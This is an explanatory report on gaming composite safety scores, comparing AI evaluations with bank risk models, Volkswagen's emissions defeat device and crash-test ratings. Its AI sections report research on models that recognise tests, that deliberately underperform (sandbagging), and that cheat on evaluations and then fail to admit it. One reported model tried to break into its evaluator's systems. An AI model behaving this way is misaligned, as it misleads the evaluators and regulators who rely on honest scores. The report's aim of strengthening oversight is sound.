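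Safety tests with the same label can also rank models very differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 tests rank models. Tests that shared a capability label mostly agreed, but correlations between tests that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" were often near zero or negative. According to the paper, the tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated qualities. But a regulator who sees "refusal: 92" also needs to know which test produced it. A developer allowed to choose its own refusal test can look for one on which its model happens to do well.

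### Promises too vague to break

Governance components often rely on a developer's written commitments, which the developer can make easier to meet by weakening them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, shows that many developers say they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". They often promise to develop protections without specifying them. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would accept, and their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" without tying them to anything measurable.

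Some vagueness is reasonable because nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and a precise promise could commit a developer to the wrong protection. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may therefore be pragmatic. But scientific uncertainty doesn't explain all of the vagueness. In risk analysis, where methods are still immature, a developer that matched the best score among the twelve on every criterion would get only 28%, and the median developer scored 17%. In governance, the same developer would get 75%, yet the median was 20%. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer.

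A developer may do more or less than its framework promises. Low scores also don't show that anyone chose vague wording to escape scrutiny. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

Developers can also withdraw a clear promise. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached red lines. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do, presumably because a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have likewise publicly supported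 the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

The institute's reviewers called the weaker pledges a "moving goalpost". The companies' reason may be sincere, but the change still makes an auditor's job harder. Under the old pledges, an auditor had to establish whether a model had approached a red line. Now that the pledges depend on competitors, the auditor also has to judge what those competitors are doing, and the competitors hold most of the evidence.

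A developer can also keep a promise but change the threshold that triggers it. Suppose Larkfield promises stronger protections for any model that completes at least half of a set of biology tasks. Its new model completes 55%, so Larkfield raises the threshold to 60% and releases the model with its existing protections. Larkfield may have good grounds, such as evidence that the tasks were easier than it had thought. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has adapted its commitments or weakened them unless it publishes a record of changes with reasons. Illinois will require such a record for material changes. A scorer could also assess each model against both the threshold in force when testing began and the one in force at release.

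### Models that recognise a test

A model's behavior can distort its safety score even if the developer reports everything honestly. Frontier models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This evaluation awareness distorts a safety score only if it changes what models do during the test.

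*SayDo* (2026) tested whether models will carry out hazardous tasks, ranging from single chat answers to continuous control of a robot. Where their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of continuous-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries showed no suspicion, and the GPT models' reasoning was visible too rarely for a firm conclusion. A low reported rate may therefore mean only that a developer shows little of its model's reasoning.

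DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Suppose suspicion caused the whole difference. If a model suspected a test in one episode out of five, the measured unsafe rate would be 36%, compared with 39% in ordinary use, which is a tolerable error. If it suspected a test in every episode, the measured rate would be 24%, and the score would seriously understate the danger.

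Suspicion may not cause the difference. A blatantly dangerous request might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and *SayDo* found no sign that suspicion systematically changes outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct. It then decided that the test probably called for doing the task, and did it.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing written reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. A third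 found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The paper also notes that rates of test awareness based on what models write may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluation awareness also has no single obvious measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. The score for an "evaluation awareness" component would therefore depend heavily on the method used. In at least one case, evaluation awareness left another component without a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

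Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test questions in the style of real requests, varying the format, and including controls to check whether the rewriting itself changes the results. If a model refuses the original question but helps with the rewritten one, its refusal rate on the original test probably overstates how often it would refuse in ordinary use. Of the 40 behavioural tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 34 took place in closed, artificial environments, so there is plenty of room to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, their work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They examined whether models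 sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company.

Evaluators could also build tests from records of real use, with personal details removed. These tests should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. But customers seldom ask for help with biological weapons, so evaluators would often have to add the dangerous part themselves. Because the developer holds the records, the auditor should choose which ones to sample.

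### Models that hold back or cheat

Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities suggest that a model is safe, so a model that deliberately underperforms can look safer than it is. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, so an auditor has reason to read every instruction the model received during a test. Some models have also underperformed without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research found that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests after reading documentation that said high scores would trigger the removal of some of their knowledge. That experiment was staged, and neither finding shows that a model has deliberately underperformed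 in an official test.

The evidence of cheating is much firmer. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it, without being told to. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, such as attacking a system other than the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

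These rates are minimums, because AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and the monitor may have missed some. If it missed one in five, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is mildly encouraging because it implies that developers can influence the rate. However, AISI notes that researchers reported such behaviour more than a year ago and that training it away may not be easy.

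AISI does not claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But one model's persistence was alarming regardless of the reason for it. After AISI accidentally made a task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

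Cheating by a model can raise or lower its composite safety score, depending on how the affected component is scored. Undetected cheating on a cybersecurity test makes the model look better at the intended task, which lowers its safety score if capability is counted as a risk. Undetected cheating on a test of whether the model completes safety research reliably would raise the score. An auditor therefore can't assume that the errors make the model look less safe than it is.

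Asking a model whether it cheated and relying on its written reasoning are both poor checks. The reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI has people review the records of every capability test it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the results. It worries that faster releases will leave evaluators less time for these reviews. A regulator that wants reliable component scores will need to allow time for review when it sets deadlines, and to publish how many records the reviewers read.

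## What happened when regulators audited banks' risk figures?

Since 2007, regulators in many countries have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and have based capital requirements on those estimates. Banks therefore have a lot to gain from low estimates. Economists can check the estimates against actual defaults, but nobody can yet check an AI safety score against outcomes in this way.

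### Many estimates, one requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and other creditors lost anything. Regulators want riskier banks to hold more of it, so they multiply each of a bank's assets by a risk weight and add up the results:

Risk-weighted assets = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here L is the size of a loan or other asset, and w is its risk weight. The bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, and it has to stay above a minimum. Risk-weighted assets are in effect a composite score in which lower is better.

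The first international agreement on these weights, Basel I (1988), put assets into a few groups with fixed weights. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a shaky firm as to a solid one. Shaky firms paid more interest, which gave banks an incentive to lend to them. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, was meant to remove this incentive. It let banks choose between a standard approach, with mostly fixed weights, and an internal approach, which uses the bank's own statistical model once its supervisor has approved it. The model's main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose on a default, how much the borrower would owe at the time, and the loan's maturity.

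Suppose a bank has €6 billion of capital and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. If a new model lowers its risk-weighted assets to €40 billion, the ratio rises to 15%, though its loans and capital haven't changed. Without the new model, the bank would have needed another €1.5 billion of capital to reach 15%.

Supervisors audited banks' risk models before banks could use them for regulatory purposes. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe how this worked in Germany. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well, and then had to validate the model every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors lacked the resources to examine them all at once.

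### The same borrower, two estimates

That backlog created a natural experiment. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, but also had to report default probabilities for the loans still waiting. For a few years, some of a bank's estimates therefore determined its capital requirement while others did not.

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. They focused on the 45 banks that had adopted internal models, out of 1,603 in their data.

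| | Loans where the estimate set the capital requirement | Loans still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew they were risky. However, the researchers had to infer these interest rates from other records and could do so for only part of the sample. By a rough calculation, replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

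Averages could mislead if the two groups of borrowers differed, so the researchers also compared different banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same firm would default. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't, which reduced the requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5% for a typical loan. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital and at banks that did more lending.

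The underestimation was concentrated in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not fall significantly. None of this required anyone to falsify a record, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud or explicit manipulation. They compare the result to Goodhart's law because the models measured risk less well once capital requirements depended on them.

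The approved models were also better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. A model can do this well and still underestimate risk. For example, halving every borrower's estimated default probability doesn't change their ranking. An auditor who checks only the ranking will pass such a model, and the bank will hold too little capital.

Banks seemed to under-report risk less for the few firms that outside agencies had rated, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating. Under-reporting was worse under the advanced version, in which banks had more to estimate and so more discretion.

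### When banks share a loan

Large American loans allow a similar comparison, because several banks often lend to one borrower under a single agreement. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential reports from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They took the median risk estimate for each loan as a benchmark and looked for banks whose estimates were regularly above or below it.

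Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates of default probability were as much as one percentage point lower than those of high-capital banks, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. Low-capital banks may simply be less cautious, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time and found the same pattern. It was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the estimates reflected less of what the banks knew.

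Behn and colleagues found the most under-reporting for the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the most for the riskiest. Both explain their result by the capital formula, in which a small cut in a loan's estimated default probability saves more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues argue that this makes cheating on safe loans more rewarding. Plosser and Santos argue that a bank has to lower the estimate further on a risky loan to get the same saving. The findings may be compatible, since a large gap in percentage points can be a small proportion of a high default probability. But because the formula can be used to explain either pattern, the explanation is weaker evidence of motive than it first appears. The link both studies found between under-reporting and scarce capital is more convincing evidence.

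Disagreement between banks doesn't prove gaming either. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks' estimates for loans they shared. Default probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low, so much of the variation could come from honest differences in method.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

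Supervisors could see from public accounts that banks' risk figures varied widely. In December 2011, risk-weighted assets for market risk equaled 10% of trading assets at BNP Paribas and 80% at UniCredit, according to Business Standard. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from different holdings and how much from different models.

The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standards, tried to separate the two by inventing a portfolio and asking every bank to calculate its risk. Because the holdings were identical, any difference in the answers had to come from the models or the rules. *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* gives the results for 15 international banks. For a second exercise, reported in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Committee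 collected 32 banks' risk estimates for real governments, banks and companies, along with supervisory data on more than 100 banks. It found considerable variation in average risk weights for credit.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) now compares banks' risk figures every year. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) uses hypothetical portfolios to find outliers, and national supervisors then assess those banks. Structured Retail Products' *EBA flags stronger alignment in EU banks risk models in 2025 benchmarking* reports that consistency improved for market and credit risk, though some variation remained.

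Banks' figures can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose five banks calculate that the same portfolio needs €40 million, €42 million, €43 million, €45 million and €80 million of capital. The fifth bank will have to explain its figure, even if €80 million is correct and the other four banks are wrong. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. A bank may also take more care over a test portfolio than over its own. A similar problem arises when AI models recognise that they are being tested.

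### Testing forecasts against losses

Back-testing compares a forecast with what happened, so it doesn't rely on the other banks. Supervisors use it for trading, where banks make or lose money every day. A bank's model produces a figure called value at risk. At the usual 99% level, a figure of €10 million for tomorrow means the bank estimates a 1% chance of losing more than that. A day on which it loses more than the figure is called an exception.

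Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, explain how exceptions affected capital under the rules they studied. The requirement was value at risk over ten days, multiplied by a number that depended on the past year's exceptions:

| Zone | Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Between 3 and 4 |
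| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

A bank that understates its risk is penalized late, if at all. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million, so that it should hold €300 million, but it reports €88 million and holds €264 million. If daily results follow a bell curve, a figure 12% too low roughly doubles the rate of exceptions, to two days in 100. The bank can then expect five exceptions over 250 trading days, but if exceptions are independent, it still has about a 44% chance of having four or fewer and staying in the green zone. An honest bank has about an 11% chance of having five or more and being penalized undeservedly. A stricter threshold would catch more banks that understate their risk, but it would also penalize honest banks more often.

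If the bank that reported €88 million ends up in the red zone, it will have to hold €352 million, more than if it had told the truth. By then it may have recovered, or may be able to raise money more cheaply. Begley and colleagues suspected that banks in difficulty would take this gamble, and studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but its rate of exceptions should stay at one day in 100. A rise in exceptions therefore means that the reported figure was too low, however much risk the bank was taking.

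The banks' risk figures were too high before and after the financial crisis and far too low during it, when supervisors most needed them. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the average for the whole period, 0.54, might have been satisfied.

Market turmoil explains part of this, since models based on past prices adapt slowly, but it doesn't easily explain why exceptions rose most at banks that had just lost capital. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for conditions that affected every bank at the time. When capital was low, banks' reported risk figures also responded less to recent market swings, which may be how banks kept the figures down.

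The zones may have made the problem worse. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank in the green zone has a strong reason to stay there, while a bank that has just left it already faces much of the extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another exception. Model quality seems unlikely to fully explain the gap, even if some banks' models were worse to begin with, because there is no obvious reason for quality to change abruptly between four exceptions and five.

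### Sending in the inspectors

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began reviewing banks' internal models in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers models for loans, trading and the risk that a trading partner defaults. Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The ECB estimated that about a third of the findings had a material impact.

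The ECB said that correcting the banks' models raised their risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, because the banks had underestimated their risk. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021) put the resulting drop in banks' main capital ratio at 0.71 percentage points, so a bank with a ratio of 14% would have fallen to 13.29% without losing any money.

The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using internal models, in some cases with conditions. The findings included many failures to follow the rules, and the €275 billion increase does not measure how much risk banks deliberately hid. If the mistakes had been random, correcting them might have changed the total very little, because some would have overstated risk and others understated it. The large increase suggests that the mistakes tended to favour the banks. It could also partly reflect what the inspectors were looking for, since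 supervisors worry more about too little capital than too much.

The review took five years from launch to publication, and the banks' models were fairly stable. At that pace, an AI regulator would report on models that developers had long since replaced. But on-site inspections found faults in models that supervisors had already approved, and the ECB could order banks to fix them by a deadline.

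### Limiting what a model can save

The output floor takes a different approach and limits the reward for a low estimate. It applies to the bank's total:

Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (a) the total from internal models and (b) the floor percentage × the total under the standard approach

The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on a final floor of 72.5%. The European Union is phasing it in, starting at 50% in 2025 and rising by five points a year to 70% in 2029, then to 72.5% in 2030. Britain has scheduled its version to start in January 2027.

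Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard approach and €60 billion under its own models. The floor makes no difference in 2026, because €60 billion is more than 55% of €100 billion. In 2030 the bank will have to use €72.5 billion, and lowering its own estimates further will not reduce that figure.

A supervisor can apply the floor without proving that a model is wrong or that anyone meant to mislead. But the floor applies to the total, so a high figure for one type of loan can offset a low figure for another. If a bank's mortgages and company loans each have risk-weighted assets of €50 billion under the standard approach, its models could produce figures of €20 billion and €55 billion, and the €75 billion total would still clear the final floor. The mortgage figure might be far too low. A floor also penalizes a bank whose loans really are safe. Once the floor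 applies, the bank again has a reason to prefer risky loans that the standard approach treats as average, a problem Basel II was meant to remove.

### A score that matters on one day

Risk-weighted assets measure how likely a bank is to lose money. Supervisors use another composite to measure how much damage its failure would do to everyone else. The score for global systemically important banks is perhaps the closest thing in finance to a composite safety score, because it adds up unlike qualities with fixed weights and sorts the results into grades. The Basel Committee gives each of five categories a weight of 20%:

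| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries |

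For each item, a supervisor divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 5% of the total gets 500 points for that item, and its overall score is the weighted average of its item scores. Banks that score at least 130 need extra capital, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises to 1.5% at 230 points and increases in steps at higher scores.

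Many of the items are amounts on the bank's books at the end of the year, which encourages window dressing, where a bank changes a figure only for the reporting date. Payments and underwriting are harder to manipulate this way because the bank reports a full-year total. In 2020 the Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende found that large American banks reduced their extra capital requirements mainly by cutting derivatives in the last quarter. Markus Behn and other ECB economists have also found that European banks shrink scored activities at the end of the year.

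Suppose a bank scores 232 for most of the year, just high enough to need 1.5% of extra capital. It has €30 trillion of derivatives out of a total of €600 trillion. (These are notional amounts, which determine the payments on a contract and are much larger than the sums at risk.) Derivatives are one of three equally weighted items under complexity, so their weight is one-fifteenth:

- For most of the year: 30 / 600 × 10,000 / 15 = 33.3 points
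- On 31 December, after the bank cancels €3 trillion of contracts: 27 / 600 × 10,000 / 15 = 30 points

The bank's score falls by 3.3 points to 228.7, which takes it below 230. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €2.5 billion less capital. It signs similar contracts in January. (The calculation treats the €600 trillion total as fixed, though the bank's own cut would reduce it slightly.)

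Every figure the bank reported was correct, and an auditor who checked its books on 31 December would confirm them. If the score were based on the average of twelve month-end figures, one low month would only bring it down to 231.7, and the bank would stay in the higher group. To get below 230, the bank would have to go without the contracts at eight of the twelve month-ends. It would then really be less complex for most of the year, as the regulator wanted.

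In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year for most items instead of year-end amounts. The Federal Reserve had proposed averaging for American banks in July 2023. It also proposed narrower steps between capital requirements, so that a bank would gain less by getting below a threshold. Basel standards don't bind banks directly, so a bank must keep reporting year-end amounts until its national authority changes its own rules.

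### Which of these methods would work for AI?

Several of the methods don't depend on counting disasters. A regulator could give every developer the same open model and ask each one to test it for a specific danger, such as helping with biological weapons. If one developer scored the model at 20% on a danger scale and another scored it at 60%, their scores for their own models would not be comparable either. The exercise wouldn't show whether developers tested their own models as thoroughly, and their scores might all be wrong in the same direction.

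An auditor could also look for estimates that a developer made for some other purpose. Interest rates were informative about German loans because banks lost money if they set them too low. Similarly, if Larkfield tells a regulator that its agents almost never misuse their access but won't give them access to its own payroll system, the auditor should ask why. The banks that under-reported risk the most were those short of capital. This suggests watching most closely the developer that a delay would hurt most, although nobody has tested this in AI.

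Larkfield could easily copy banks' window dressing by tightening its filters for the week of an assessment and loosening them when customers complain. Assessors could make this harder by testing on random dates through ordinary accounts and averaging the results. Like a bank whose figures are averaged, Larkfield would then have to keep up the change for longer to improve its score.

The output floor is harder to copy because it needs a crude but adequate standard calculation to fall back on. Banking had decades of experience with fixed weights before it had internal models. A regulator could require a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain capability level, whatever the developer's own assessment, but experts agree much less about which safeguards to require.

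The biggest difference is how many outcomes are available to check the estimates against. The German data covered 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone, so even a default rate of 2% meant more than 1,000 defaults to compare with the estimates. AI has not caused catastrophes in anything like those numbers. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1% would take about 300 years of operation without one. Ten developers could accumulate that in 30 years if they were all equally risky and their models never changed.

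Banks have a milder version of this problem with borrowers that rarely default, and the ECB's review dealt with models for those loans separately. Even with these loans, a bank can usually absorb the loss from a default and learn from it.

Regulators could still back-test claims about smaller failures. Suppose Larkfield forecasts that skilled attackers will need more than 100 hours to defeat its safeguards in nine cases out of ten. If independent teams make 50 attempts, about five should succeed within 100 hours. If 15 do, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, and the regulator has found out within months. This would test whether Larkfield knows how strong its safeguards are, but the regulator would learn much less about a failure that no one had thought to forecast.

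## What happened when cars and nursing homes were tested and rated?

An engineer can measure a car's exhaust in an afternoon, whereas checking a bank's estimates takes years of data on defaults. Official tests have still missed large risks in cars, both when a manufacturer cheated and when nobody did. A weakness of the US government's star ratings of nursing homes was that the homes supplied many of the figures themselves.

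### How Volkswagen passed the laboratory test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Before selling a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show in a laboratory test that the car's NOx emissions stayed below a limit. During the test, the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Staying below the limit all the time required extra fuel or a tank of urea solution that someone had to refill, depending on the design.

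Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency listed the signs the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, a car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes while nobody steers, which rarely happens on a road. The software ran the emission controls fully when the signs matched a test and turned them down otherwise. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

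The researchers who exposed the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could be clean, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), an engine research centre at West Virginia University. The ICCT paid the centre about $69,000 to test diesels on American roads, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues' (2016) own account of the project.

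Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars for their report *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), which does not name the makers. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the California air regulator's laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

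| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests should have been easier, because the researchers started them with a warm engine, while the laboratory test includes a cold start. The researchers had also checked the cars for faults and found none. Car A's emissions rose by 19% to 90% while it cleaned its soot filter, far too little to explain the gap.

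A less thorough road test could have missed the problem. Car B averaged six times the limit on a long highway trip between California and Washington State but stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed, once the scandal broke, that Cars A and B were Volkswagens. The researchers had found the gap in one spring of driving. CAFEE's timeline lists a voluntary recall in December 2014 and the engineers' admission on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the researchers delivered their report.

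An auditor who reran the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's emissions figures, as California's laboratory did, because they were accurate for the car on rollers. The researchers needed only the car and an instrument to find that its emissions in traffic were different. They did this without the company's permission, documents or source code.

### Europe's road tests

European officials already knew that laboratory tests understated diesel cars' emissions on the road. ICCT (2014) combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars and noted that a European Commission working group was preparing to add a road test to the approval process. The Volkswagen scandal made it much harder for manufacturers to resist that test.

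Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments on board. Traffic, weather and the driver vary from one test to the next, so software can't recognize the test simply by looking for a fixed schedule of speeds. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then 1.43 times and later 1.1 times for newly approved models, which lowered the ceiling for a diesel car from 168 to 88 milligrams per kilometre. The test still covers only certain conditions, including set ranges of temperature and altitude, and a car may emit more outside them.

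A road test before approval provides little evidence about the cars that owners are driving three years later. Since 2020, each EU country has therefore had to test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, or 50 for two million registrations. The Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars have since shown far lower NOx from diesels approved under the road-test rules than from earlier diesels. Some of the drop probably reflects carmakers' fear of another scandal, which is hard to separate from the effect of the rules.

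Older cars were harder to fix. Volkswagen updated the software in its European diesels, but with the update, one emission control worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15°C and 33°C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a temperature window was itself a defeat device. A regulator that orders an AI developer to fix a fault should test the fix under conditions the developer doesn't know in advance.

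### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that car insurers fund, rates new cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, which imitates clipping a tree or a pole. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. The test is hard to pass because the impact misses most of the structure that absorbs the energy of a head-on crash. At first about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

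Manufacturers wanted better ratings, partly because the institute's safety awards depended on them. By mid-2016 thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS engineers wondered whether the passenger was any safer. They took seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings and crashed them on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results, where "intrusion" means how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space for its occupants:

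| Vehicle | Passenger's side | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
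| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door-hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that isn't visible. An auditor who reads a description of a safeguard has a similar problem.

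IIHS also repeated an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. This is probably because countries where people drive on the left run that test on the opposite side, so a car sold worldwide has to be strong on both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers did not have the same reason to make both sides equally strong for it. For AI, this suggests that two regulators with somewhat different tests may protect the public better than two with identical ones.

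Nobody cheated, and the driver's-side ratings were accurate. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, because cars often carry a driver and no passenger. The gap between driver and passenger protection fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of rewarding only one of several tasks, except that passenger protection may have improved more slowly rather than getting worse.

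IIHS responded with a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award in 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars tested, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal (IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017)). None had a marginal or poor rating for structure, and the main remaining problem was airbags that failed to protect the passenger's head. IIHS had said a year earlier that it was considering the rating, and some manufacturers had evidently started work. *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) still reports one marginal and one poor result in a further round. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

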